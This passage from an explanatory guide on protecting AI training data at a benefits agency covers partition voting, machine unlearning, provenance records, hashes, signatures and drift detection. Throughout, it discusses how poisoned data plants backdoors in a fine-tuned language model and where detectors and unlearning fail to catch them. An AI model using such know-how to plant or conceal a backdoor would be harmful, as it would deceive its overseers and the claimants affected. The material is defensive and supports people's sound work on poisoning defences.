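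Sun and colleagues found that the method detected stronger attacks better and wrongly flagged few clean models. Because of the 60% threshold, it will usually miss poison that shows in only a third of answers. It will also miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger. The auditor needs access to both models and at least the five most probable next words at each step. The benefits agency has this access for its own fine-tuned assistant if it kept a copy of the base model, but a supplier may not offer the same access to earlier versions of the base model.

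### Partition voting

Filters and audits fail when poisoned data does not resemble anything the defender expected. Partition voting, described in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), avoids this problem because it does not try to identify poisoned data.

1. Compute a number from each record's contents and use it to assign the record to one of many groups. The assignment must not depend on any other record.
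2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. For a new case, let every model vote, and take the answer with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting one record changes one group, and so at most one vote. If an attacker inserts or deletes k records, the worst outcome is that k models switch from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner then loses k votes and the runner-up gains k. If V₁ and V₂ are their original votes, the result is safe when

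V₁ − k > V₂ + k, or V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If 100 models split 70 to 30, any 19 insertions or deletions of records leave the result unchanged, because the vote is still 51 to 49 in the worst case. A twentieth change could produce a tie, which Levine and Feizi settle by a fixed rule, so the guarantee extends to 20 if the rule favours the original winner. Altering a record counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly in a different group. The result is therefore also unchanged by nine altered records.

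The proof doesn't depend on what the records contain, so it covers clean-label attacks and poison that no filter can detect. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the proof also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have worked on a model trained on clean data.

Combining models protects against poison only if they train on separate data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice to combine "multiple, distinct AI models" does not include this condition. A random forest combines many models, yet a single poisoned row changed its answer for almost every target in several of the datasets discussed earlier. Each tree usually trains on a random sample of the same file, and any one record appears in about 63% of the samples.

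### What the guarantee costs

To guarantee a result against 250 insertions or deletions, the agency would need a lead of 501 votes. Even if every model agreed, it would need 501 models, each trained on about 399 of its 200,000 claims. If the models split 70–30, it would need 1,253 models with about 160 claims each. If 2% of claims were fraudulent, each of those 1,253 models would have about three fraudulent claims in its training data.

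Small groups of claimants suffer most. The 40 past claims from people who rent out a room could reach at most 40 of the 501 models, and the rest would be trained on no such claims. The attacker's ten false records could reach only ten models, so the attack would fail, but the system would also miss a real pattern of fraud in that group because too few models would be trained on it.

The overall loss of accuracy depends on how much data the task needs. Levine and Feizi tested three sets of images.

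| Task | Number of models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived by at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

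Digits are easy to tell apart, so 1,200 models trained on about 50 images each did well together, even though a single model was right only 77% of the time. For photographs, adding more models weakened the guarantee, because weak models disagree and the winning label's lead in votes shrinks.

Accuracy falls much less if the agency trusts its records and worries only about the labels. Levine and Feizi trained every model on all the photographs without labels and gave each model the labels for only its own group. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.02%, and the predictions for at least half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. This method would suit an agency that fears an employee may relabel closed cases, although a model may learn less from unlabeled claims than from unlabeled photographs.

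Partition voting now works for language models too. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a small model, which learned to choose the right software tool for a request. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to force a different valid choice. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds, though running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

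Voting can also help when there is more poisoned data than its guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of another dataset, far more than the guarantee covers for a vote among 20 models. In the worst case they report, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% against the vote. Voting does not protect against poison in the base model, because all the copies start from the same weights and could share the same backdoor.

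Later work has strengthened the guarantee without removing its drawbacks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version that uses each record to train several models, according to a fixed plan. A guarantee with much smaller drawbacks may be impossible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve.

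### Removing poison after training

Once an agency finds poisoned records, the surest remedy is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation by editing the trained model to remove the effect of chosen records.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each method every poisoned record and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining across the attacks.

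Further training on clean images came closest to matching retraining from scratch when the attack only made an image classifier less accurate. With 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000, accuracy was 69.62%. Further training on the clean images alone raised it to 86.69%, while retraining from scratch reached 89.24%. The same treatment usually failed against attacks that targeted specific cases, even when overall accuracy was high, so an agency that judged the repair by accuracy would wrongly think it had worked. A method that reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in an image classifier also failed on a language model.

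Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations and support them with tests on simple models. Poisoned records move the weights further than ordinary records do, so a small amount of computation is not enough to move them back. Poisoned records also move the weights in directions that clean records hardly affect. In the agency's logistic regression, for instance, claims without the rare occupation code do not directly change that code's weight, so further training on them would do little to remove the backdoor.

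Retraining works only if the agency has found enough of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data and the defender had identified 80% of the manipulated records. Retraining without those records did not remove the harm, because the remaining 20% were enough to cause it again in the new model.

Unlearning sometimes has an advantage here. One method, selective synaptic dampening, reduces the weights most closely associated with the known poison. It removed a simple image backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned records. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But selective synaptic dampening was also one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues found inadequate against other attacks, and *MUBox* (2025) reports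 that results vary greatly with the type of poison. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker can also design records that make later unlearning slower and more computationally demanding.

The benefits agency has little reason to take these risks with its fraud-risk model, because training a logistic regression on 200,000 claims takes little compute. If the agency used partition voting, it could remove a claim completely by retraining the one model trained on that claim. For the staff assistant, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning from the supplier's original base model. If the base model itself was poisoned, only the supplier could retrain it.

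Suppose the agency's filter finds 200 of the 250 poisoned documents. The 50 that remain could be enough to recreate the backdoor when the agency repeats the fine-tuning. Removing everything from the same source as the 200, including documents that look harmless, would be safer, but the agency can do this only if it knows where each document came from.

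## What provenance records, hashes and signatures prove

A provenance record describes a piece of data's history. The benefits agency could use a good record of its 1,000,000 bought documents to find and remove every other document from the same source as the poisoned ones it had detected. The record would be much less useful if it had gaps or if the attacker could have edited it. Cryptography can expose later changes to a file or record, but it cannot guarantee that the original entries were true.

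### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model of provenance with three basic elements, in 2013.

- An **entity** is a thing with a history, such as a file, a passage of text or a trained model. A new version of a document is a new entity.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Converting a PDF to plain text is an activity.
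- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. Agents can be people, organisations or software.

PROV also has standard links that connect an activity to the entities it used and generated, a new entity to the one it derives from, and an agent to the agent it acts for. A record can therefore identify both the program that ran a step and the team responsible for that program.

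The table follows one document, the seventh version of the agency's guidance on rent from lodgers, into the staff assistant's retrieval store.

| Date | Activity | Used | Generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Drafting | Version 6 and the new regulations | Version 7 as an office file | A policy officer |
| 4 March | Approval and publication | The office file | A PDF on the agency's website | The head of policy and the web team |
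| 5 March, 02:00 | Download | The PDF on the website | The data team's copy | A download program, for the data team |
| 5 March, 02:01 | Text extraction | The data team's copy | A plain-text file | A conversion program, for the data team |
| 5 March, 02:02 | Splitting | The plain-text file | 12 passages | A splitting program, for the data team |
| 5 March, 02:03 | Indexing | The 12 passages | 12 lists of numbers in the retrieval store | A supplier's model, for the data team |

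Suppose the assistant tells a caseworker to ignore the first £750 of a lodger's rent, when the published guidance gives £7.50. The data team can trace the links back from the passage and find £750 in the plain-text file but £7.50 in the downloaded PDF, which shows that the conversion program lost the decimal point. They can then follow the links forward from that program to every other document it may have damaged. A shorter record that linked the passage straight to the web page would be true but would not show where the error arose.

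### Provenance, authenticity, accuracy and permission

A file is authentic if it comes from the person or body it names as its source and nobody has altered it since. It is accurate if its contents match the facts. Permission means that a body may lawfully use the file for a particular purpose.

Data can have some of these properties and lack others. A claim form can have a complete history and still contain a lie about income. A forged guidance page is not authentic even if every rule on it is correct. A file can be authentic, accurate and fully documented but lack permission for a new use, as with the tax authority's income records. An old paper file with no recorded history may be accurate, but nobody can show that it is.

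Content credentials are signed details of origin and editing attached to a picture or other media file. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends them for tracking provenance but warns that they cannot show whether the content is true.

### What a hash proves

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The agency can compute the hash of its PDF on 5 March, store the hash separately from the file, and compute it again in September. If the two hashes match, the September file is identical to the March one.

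Two different files could in principle share a hash. For n files and a hash of k bits, the probability of any accidental match is about

p ≈ n² / 2^(k+1)

The chance that any two of a million different documents share a 256-bit hash by accident is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which the agency can ignore. Deliberate matches are a danger with the older methods MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. A dishonest seller could submit a harmless file for inspection and later deliver a harmful one with the same hash. Nobody has found a practical way to construct such pairs for SHA-256.

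A hash does not show who computed it or when. Anyone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can change the data unnoticed, so the agency should keep them under separate control. A mismatch does not show that anything important has changed, because resaving a PDF can alter its hash.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code showing that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this file. The signer keeps a private key secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. Small numbers are enough to illustrate the steps in RSA, an older scheme still in wide use.

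1. The signer picks two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, N = 33, along with another number, e = 3.
2. The signer works out the private key, d = 7. This number works because e × d = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
3. If the file's hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16.
4. To check it, anyone can divide 16³ by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

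Someone who alters the file changes its hash and needs d to produce a matching signature. Anyone who can factor N into its two primes can calculate d, so the scheme is safe only while factoring N is too hard. Factoring 33 is easy, but current keys use an N of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.

A valid signature does not by itself prove who used the private key, whose key it is, or when the signing took place. Anyone who steals the key can produce a valid signature. The link between a key and a named official depends on whoever vouches for it, usually a certificate authority, and the joint guidance recommends using a trusted one. The signing date comes from the signer's own computer unless an independent service adds a timestamp.

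The guidance also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. In the earlier case of the employee who relabelled 300 claims under a bad rule, investigators would have known at once from the signature who changed the labels, though they would still have had to find out who issued the rule.

### Hash trees and append-only logs

Signing each of 200,000 claims separately would be clumsy. A hash tree lets the agency cover them all with one signature. For four claims with hashes h₁ to h₄, the tree is

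h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

where H(a, b) is the hash of a and b joined together. The agency signs only the root. To show that claim 3 was in the set, it produces the claim, h₄ and h₁₂, and anyone can recompute the root from them. For 200,000 claims this takes 18 hashes, because 18 rounds of pairing are enough to reach a single root.

The agency could use such a proof to show an appeal tribunal that a claim was in the training data, without disclosing anyone else's claim. The agency should add a random value to each claim before hashing it, or an outsider might guess a neighbouring claim's contents and check the guess against its hash. The proof shows only that the claim is in the tree, not that its label was right or that the training program read the file.

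An append-only log records events in order and makes changes to past entries visible. Each entry's code depends on the one before:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record. If someone edits the entry for 5 March, its code changes, and so does every later one. But whoever runs the log could edit the entry and then recompute all the later codes. To prevent this, the agency can send the latest code to an outside auditor every day, and the auditor can check that the new log still leads to the old code.

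The joint guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger of data changes, partly so that no single entity can manipulate the data undetected. This protection requires someone outside the agency to hold the codes. Even then, the ledger won't show events that nobody entered, and it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Because a public body may have to delete personal data, it should store the claims outside the ledger and enter only their hashes.

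### A poisoned file signed at ingestion

Suppose the seller delivers the 1,000,000 documents on 1 June, including the 250 poisoned ones. A data engineer runs a quick check, hashes the collection, signs it and records the signature in the log. The agency checks the signature before fine-tuning in August and again during an audit in October. The signature is valid both times, even though fine-tuning on the poisoned documents has given the assistant a backdoor by the time of the audit.

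The cryptography worked correctly, and the file is the one the engineer signed, but it was poisoned before the engineer saw it. If a colleague had deleted the 250 poisoned documents in July, the August check would have failed, and the joint guidance would have required the agency to abort training and audit the database. An agency that treats every valid signature as a sign of safe data would therefore favour the poisoned version over the clean one.

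The signature still narrows the investigation. If the engineer was honest and the key was safe, the poisoning happened before 1 June. Investigators can rule out anyone who only had access after that date, concentrate on the seller and its sources, and identify every model trained on the same file. If the seller had signed the collection in April, investigators might have been able to trace the poisoning to an even earlier date.

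Signatures from the original authors would extend the provenance chain as far back as possible, but they would not stop an author from writing something false or malicious. An attacker can validly sign their own documents, and a claimant can sign a false claim.

The joint guidance advises buyers to verify a dataset as far as possible before ingesting it and to include a signature in that process. Because the signature's value depends on the verification, the engineer should sign a statement of the checks along with the file. In the earlier screening example, the engineer might state that a filter flagged 10,250 documents and staff read none of them. A later user would then know not to treat the collection as clean. The agency should also retest signed data when better detectors become available.

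An agency can shorten the period in which records it creates could be altered without detection. If it hashes the claims file once a night, an employee can change five labels during the day, before the hash is computed. Later changes to a claim can be detected if the agency hashes each claim when the case closes.

### Testing a provenance record

An auditor can look for faults in a provenance record without knowing whether the data is poisoned. Each fault may have an innocent cause.

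| Fault | How to find it | Innocent cause | Serious cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Trace every file to the activity that produced it | Someone ran a script by hand | Someone added records outside the normal process |
| Impossible date | Look for files used before they existed | A wrong clock or time zone | Someone wrote the record afterwards |
| Hash mismatch | Recompute the hash | Someone resaved the file | Someone altered the contents |
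| Dead source address | Open every address | The site moved its pages | The source never existed |
| Contradictory licence | Compare the licence with the source's own terms | Someone copied a default entry | The seller had no right to supply the data |

Counting documents can reveal a missing step. If 1,000,000 documents went into a program that removed 12,000 duplicates, 988,000 should have come out. If the next file has 988,250, then 250 documents are unexplained. Dates can be checked too. Under the rules the W3C published to go with PROV, an activity cannot use an entity before that entity is generated. A text file extracted on 5 March from a PDF created on 9 March breaks that rule.

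The most convincing test is to repeat a step and compare the result with the file on record, which is possible only if the earlier version still exists. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, states that documentation should explain whether, why and how anyone modified the data. It also describes providing both the modified and unmodified data as good practice.

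Dead links are common even for official sources. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) removed 203 databases between 21 January and 11 February 2025, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025). Some of the CDC's data later came back with different wording, as Public Health Post's *Why Is Federal Health Data Disappearing?* reports. Whether a link still works therefore doesn't show whether a provenance record is accurate, because the publisher may have removed or changed the data, or an attacker may have bought the domain. A hash from the original download is much better evidence.

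A licence entry that contradicts the source's actual licence is easy to spot when the source is well known. Wikipedia's text, for example, is generally under a licence that requires users to give credit and to share adaptations on the same terms. If a seller's record lists Wikipedia articles as public domain, probably nobody checked that entry, and the auditor should trust the record's other entries less.

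A careful forger can write a record that passes all these tests. Evidence from outside the record, such as an archive's copy of the web page or the source's own download log, is harder to fake.

### Tracking individual records

Most tools for managing data versions track whole files or datasets. With these tools, an agency that knows only that a poisoner contributed to a collection must delete all of it or guess which documents to remove. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool that keeps each training record linked to its authors.

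The tool stores three linked lists: the authors, the source sections with their licences and years, and a SHA-256 hash of each training record with the sections it came from. A developer adds one instruction to the program that writes the training file, and the tool makes the entries. Before training a language model, developers usually convert documents to tokens and pack them into long files that no longer show who wrote what, so a separate list stores the number of tokens from each document, in order. Adding up the counts gives each document's position.

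Xue tested the tool on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on 99. Deleting all 10,000 to remove that person's work would destroy 101 times as many records as necessary. For an automated account that had edited 7,953 records, the factor was 1.3. The paper's abstract presents these figures as a reduction from 101 to 1.3, but they describe different contributors. All the records these two contributors had edited also had other authors, so deleting them would remove those authors' text too.

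How much the tool slows processing depends on the data-processing framework used with it. Tracking slowed the processing of Wikipedia by 1.3% to 4.0% with one common framework and by 2.1% to 19.0% with another. On Linux source code, the slowdown with the second framework reached 41.2%. Tracking also increased storage for Wikipedia by 23% to 33%. Finding all of one author's records in the full set took about 80 milliseconds.

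OriginBlame passes on existing authorship information. It cannot discover who wrote a document or add provenance to an existing dataset, so it would not help with documents whose authors the seller never recorded. It also links sources directly to the finished training file without recording the steps between, so it would not have located the conversion error in the lodger guidance.

If someone edits the training file, the tool can relink changed records to their old sources when the wording is similar enough. In tests that altered, deleted and added text, similarity matching and exact matching together recovered 96% to 98% of the links. Relinking by similarity is risky when the edit may be an attempt at poisoning, because a document with a short trigger added could inherit the history of the clean original. An agency should mark links made by similarity as inferred.

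Xue suggests that operators can protect contributors by replacing each name and email address with a hash of the two. This is weak protection in a public body, because anyone with a staff list can hash each name and email address on it and look for matches.

Finding the right records also does not remove their effect on a model. Xue applied an unlearning method to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Applying it to the target author's records did less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge than applying it to the same number of random records. Perplexity on the text to be kept rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0, compared with 7.4 to 7.5 for the random records. But when given part of the text, the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers it was supposed to forget. Each experiment ran only once.

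### Missing versions in Brasil Participativo

Brasil Participativo is a government platform where Brazilians propose and vote on public policies. In its first two years, about 1.6 million people registered and submitted more than 42,000 proposals. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025) examines the development of a model that sorts these proposals into 36 subjects.

The developers received their data mainly as a static file with no version, no agreed structure and no provenance information. They could repeat an earlier run exactly by using the same data file and code. When they compared runs on different data files, they had to reconcile the inputs by hand, and in some cases they could not reconstruct an earlier output. If the benefits agency had the same problem, it would be unable to explain a March fraud score to a tribunal in September.

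Slow access was part of the cause. One interviewee reported that initial access to the database took six to eight months and that later requests usually took two or three. Staff used local copies and samples instead, which let them keep working but made the work harder to trace. In later experiments, the team stored each run's settings and identified its test data by a cryptographic hash.

Some of the project's data was also well documented but poor. A language model had labelled 10,186 proposals in about 95 minutes, and the team kept the files and logs, so there was a sound record of what had labelled the data and when. Three experts later labelled a sample of 200 without seeing the model's answers. Where at least two of them agreed, the model matched them in only 80 of 159 cases.

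Ferreira and Rocha relied on project documents and just three interviews at one platform. Their study shows how missing versions cause trouble, but not how common the problem is in government.

### Health datasets altered without notice

In 2022 the US Department of Veterans Affairs published a dataset on veterans' use of health care. On 5 March 2025, somebody renamed its "gender" column "sex", and the change log was still empty on 1 May. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), a study in *The Lancet*, found many similar cases.

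Freilich and Kesselheim started with datasets from that department, the CDC and the Department of Health and Human Services that were listed as modified between 20 January and 25 March 2025. They left out duplicates, datasets with no archived copy, and any that the agencies routinely updated at least monthly. They compared the remaining 232 by hand with copies in the Internet Archive and found substantial changes of wording in 114 (49%). In 106 of the 114, "sex" had replaced "gender". Only 15 of the 114 had any notice of the change.

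The 49% applies to datasets that agencies had modified in those two months, so it is not an estimate for all federal data. The study compared only words, so it cannot show whether any numbers changed. In 28 cases the new wording was more consistent, because the underlying data already used the word "sex". But where a survey had asked about gender, developers who trained a model on the relabelled column would mistake answers about gender for answers about sex. There is no evidence that anyone made the changes to influence a model, so they were not data poisoning.

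If the agencies had published a signed hash of every version in an append-only log, anyone with the old veterans' file could have detected the change at once. The new signature would have identified the office that approved the new version, and an independent timestamp would have dated it. Anyone with both versions could have compared them to find every altered word and any altered number. Researchers would not have had to depend on the Internet Archive having a copy.

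Signing each version would not have prevented or explained the changes. The department is entitled to revise and sign its own data, so the altered file would have had a valid signature. If the department had signed only the current file and discarded the old one, users could have verified the signature without learning that the data had changed. The Journalist's Resource reports that the researchers want independent archiving and want agencies to be more open.

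### How long signatures remain trustworthy

A public body may need to rely on a signature for decades. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could find the primes behind an RSA key and forge its owner's signature, though nobody has built such a computer yet. The joint guidance of 2025 therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures on data used to train and fine-tune models. One of the main standards, NIST's ML-DSA, is based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

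On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems of this kind, which one of its AI models had found. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack currently needs vastly more computation to break ML-DSA than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version. The group expects the attack to improve, but it is unclear whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standard.

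NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it has assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organisations to speed up their move to those standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. US federal agencies have a deadline of 2031, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026).

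The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends the highest security level a system can support, combinations of schemes based on different mathematics, and designs that make a scheme easy to replace. An agency can follow all three recommendations for its provenance records with little overhead. If it signs one hash-tree root a day, it can use large, slow signatures and sign the root twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends on hash functions.

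Old RSA signatures are a more immediate problem. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit RSA challenge number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number, which were found with Anthropic's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Many older systems used 1,024-bit keys, which are not much longer. Ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys, according to Ivezic (2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

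Forging an RSA signature may not require factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and reduces the estimated security of longer ones in some uses. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents from Google DeepMind further reduced the resources such forgeries require.

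A valid 1,024-bit signature dated 2009 is no longer good evidence by itself that anyone approved the file in 2009, because a forger could have made both the file and the signature this year. It is still good evidence if an independent record, such as an entry in an outside archive or a timestamp made with a stronger key, shows that the signature existed before such forgeries became practical.

An agency with old signed records should first list which keys and schemes it used. It should then compare the files with any independent copies, hash each file together with its old signature, and sign the result with a current scheme. The new signature can prove only that the file and the old signature existed on the day of re-signing, so the agency should re-sign records that have 2,048-bit signatures before anyone can forge those signatures.

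## Detecting stale data

A dataset can be authentic, unaltered and correctly signed, yet out of date. Stale data was accurate when recorded but no longer is. An entry that was wrong from the start is an error, and checking its age will not reveal the mistake.

### Four kinds of staleness

| What has changed | Example at the benefits agency | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about a person | A claimant listed as living alone has married | Ask the claimant, or check a second source |
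| The population | Rising rents bring in more claimants who have jobs | Compare current claims with the training data |
| The rule behind the labels | A new law exempts lodgers' rent, so hiding it is no longer fraud | Decide a sample of claims under the new law |
| A guidance document | Version 7 replaces version 6, which stays in the retrieval store | Compare the store with the list of guidance in force |

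The remedies also differ, because correcting the married claimant's record does not fix a model trained on a population that has since changed. Each past claim may still be accurate even though the collection no longer represents today's claimants.

Old data need not be stale. A date of birth entered in 1985 does not become outdated, and a guidance page from 2009 may still be in force. An appeal about a decision made in March calls for the record as it stood then, not the current one. Newly acquired data can also be stale, as when an agency buys a list of addresses that the seller compiled two years ago.

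How soon a record goes stale depends on how often the underlying fact changes. If a share r of people change their address each year, and the risk is the same for everyone, the chance that an address is still right after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. If 10% move each year, the chance is 90% after one year and 48% after seven. At that rate, an agency that could tolerate 5% of addresses being wrong would have to recheck them about every six months.

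How quickly an entry goes stale can also depend on its value. Entries listing people as alive eventually go out of date, unlike those listing them as dead. Similarly, "not a citizen" goes out of date far more often than "citizen", because many immigrants gain citizenship and few people lose it.

### Why a record needs two dates

A record should show when the fact was true and when somebody entered it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time.

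Suppose a lodger moves in with a claimant on 1 February. The agency makes a payment on 10 March, and the claimant reports the lodger on 20 March. If the record holds only the date the report was entered, the lodger seems to have moved in on 20 March and the payment looks correct. If it holds only the date the lodger moved in, the agency seems to have known about the lodger and overpaid anyway. With both dates, an official can see that the payment was too high and that the agency could not have known.

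Training data also needs both dates. If the training file combines a claim scored on 10 March with facts entered on 20 March, the model learns from information it will not have when it scores a new claim, so it will do better in tests than in use.

An expiry rule sets how long an agency may rely on a fact before checking it again, and the period should run from the last date the fact was known to be true. For example, suppose an income figure covers the year to 5 April 2025 and reaches the agency on 20 January 2026. Under a 12-month rule, it expires on 5 April 2026. If the agency counted from the date of entry, it could use the figure until January 2027, more than 21 months after the year it describes ended. Moving records to a new database can delay expiry further, because the software may give every record a new date of entry.

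When an entry expires, the agency should check it again. Expiry does not show that the entry is false, and an agency that stopped a payment just because an income figure had expired would be punishing the claimant for the agency's own record-keeping.

### Comparing training data with current data

The population stability index, which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores, measures how far a population has moved between bands. If e is a band's share of the training data and a is its share of current data, then

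PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the bands. Suppose the agency sorts claimants into three income bands.

| Income band | Training data | Current claims | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The index is about 0.063. No band's contribution can be negative, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as worth investigating and anything higher as a major change. The agency would therefore get no alarm, even though the share of claimants in the high band has risen by half.

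The customary levels also do not depend on the number of claims. If nothing has changed and the training file is very large, chance alone produces an average index of about (number of bands − 1)/n for n new claims. With three bands, this average is 0.1 for 20 claims and 0.001 for 2,000. An index of 0.063 from 2,000 claims would therefore be strong evidence of a real change, though not necessarily a harmful one.

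Changes in small groups hardly affect the index. People who rent out a room made up 40 of the agency's 200,000 past claims. If their share of new claims grew tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%, an index with one band for them and one for everyone else would be only 0.004. The agency should track such groups separately. It also needs a check for categories that did not exist in the training data, because the formula would divide by zero for them.

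An index calculated separately for each fact can miss a change in how the facts are related. Suppose half of all claimants are young and half are tenants. If the tenants are all young at first but all older later, neither share changes. One remedy is to mix equal numbers of past and current claims and train a simple model to tell them apart. If it is right much more than half the time on claims it has not seen, the data has changed.

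The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance recommends comparing the distributions of the training and test data. This works only if the test data is recent. Developers often make a test set by holding back part of the original file, in which case the distributions will match even if the whole file is old.

### When the rule behind the labels changes

Suppose the agency has another model, which predicts who qualifies for a heating supplement. Under the old law tenants qualified and homeowners did not, and 60% of past applicants were tenants. On 1 April a new law gives the supplement to homeowners and moves tenants to a separate scheme. For the first few weeks the same mix of people apply, so the index is

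(0.6 − 0.6) × ln(0.6/0.6) + (0.4 − 0.4) × ln(0.4/0.4) = 0

Every label in the training data is now wrong for current decisions, and so is every answer the model gives. Monitoring the model's output alone would not reveal this, because the model still approves 60% of applicants. But if officials decided just ten new claims by hand, they would disagree with the model on all ten.

Researchers usually use the term "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The joint guidance defines data drift as a change in the statistical properties of the input data, but then lists a change in "how inputs and outputs are related" among its causes. An agency that monitored only those statistical properties would miss the heating supplement.

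Checking outcomes is harder for the fraud-risk model. An investigation can take months, and the agency mostly investigates claims with high scores, so it learns little about fraud among low-scoring claims. It needs to investigate a random sample of them as well. If it found no fraud in a sample of 300, it could be about 95% confident that the fraud rate among all low-scoring claims was below 1%.

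Unlike other changes, a change in the law is one the agency knows about in advance. If each label records its reason and the version of the rule that applied, staff can find the claims labelled "fraud" only because of undeclared lodgers' rent and relabel them before the new rule takes effect. They can't identify these claims from the label "fraud" alone.

### Superseded guidance

Versions 6 and 7 of the lodger guidance may differ by one figure. Both will match a caseworker's question almost equally well, so the assistant may quote either.

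Deleting version 6 would solve this for new claims, but a caseworker reviewing last year's payment still needs last year's rule. It is better to label each document with the dates it was in force and have the software search only those in force on the date the question concerns. Staff can test this by asking questions whose answers have changed, once for a date before the change and once for a date after it.

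If the 1,000,000 purchased documents used for fine-tuning include old benefit rules, the assistant may repeat those rules even when the store is up to date.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

According to the joint guidance, gradual changes in data are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to be attempts to compromise the model through poisoning, because attackers often want a large effect quickly. The false responses to the UK vaping consultation fit this pattern, since many arrived in rapid succession.

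A patient attacker does not fit it. Six false fraud records were enough to get people who rent out a room referred to an investigator, and an attacker could add one every two months for a year. Gradual change is especially hard to notice if the agency compares each month only with the month before. If the move between income bands in the earlier example happened at one percentage point a month for ten months, no monthly index would exceed 0.0007. A comparison with the original training data would still give 0.063 at the end, though even that comparison could miss a backdoor.

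Non-malicious changes in data are often abrupt. After a new law takes effect, claims that mention lodgers might triple within a week. The guidance's first example of drift, a measurement that switches from miles to kilometres, is also abrupt.

The rule's "more likely" also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that attacks cause abrupt changes 80% of the time and innocent causes only 20% of the time, but that innocent changes are 50 times as common. The share of abrupt changes that come from attacks is then

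(1 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2) ≈ 7%

These numbers are invented, and an agency under regular attack would get a different answer. But a public body whose rules, forms and software change every year should expect most sudden changes in its data to have innocent causes. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, but determining its cause requires other evidence.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
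|---|---|
| A new law or form | The change begins on the official date, affects every office, and the claims behind it prove genuine |
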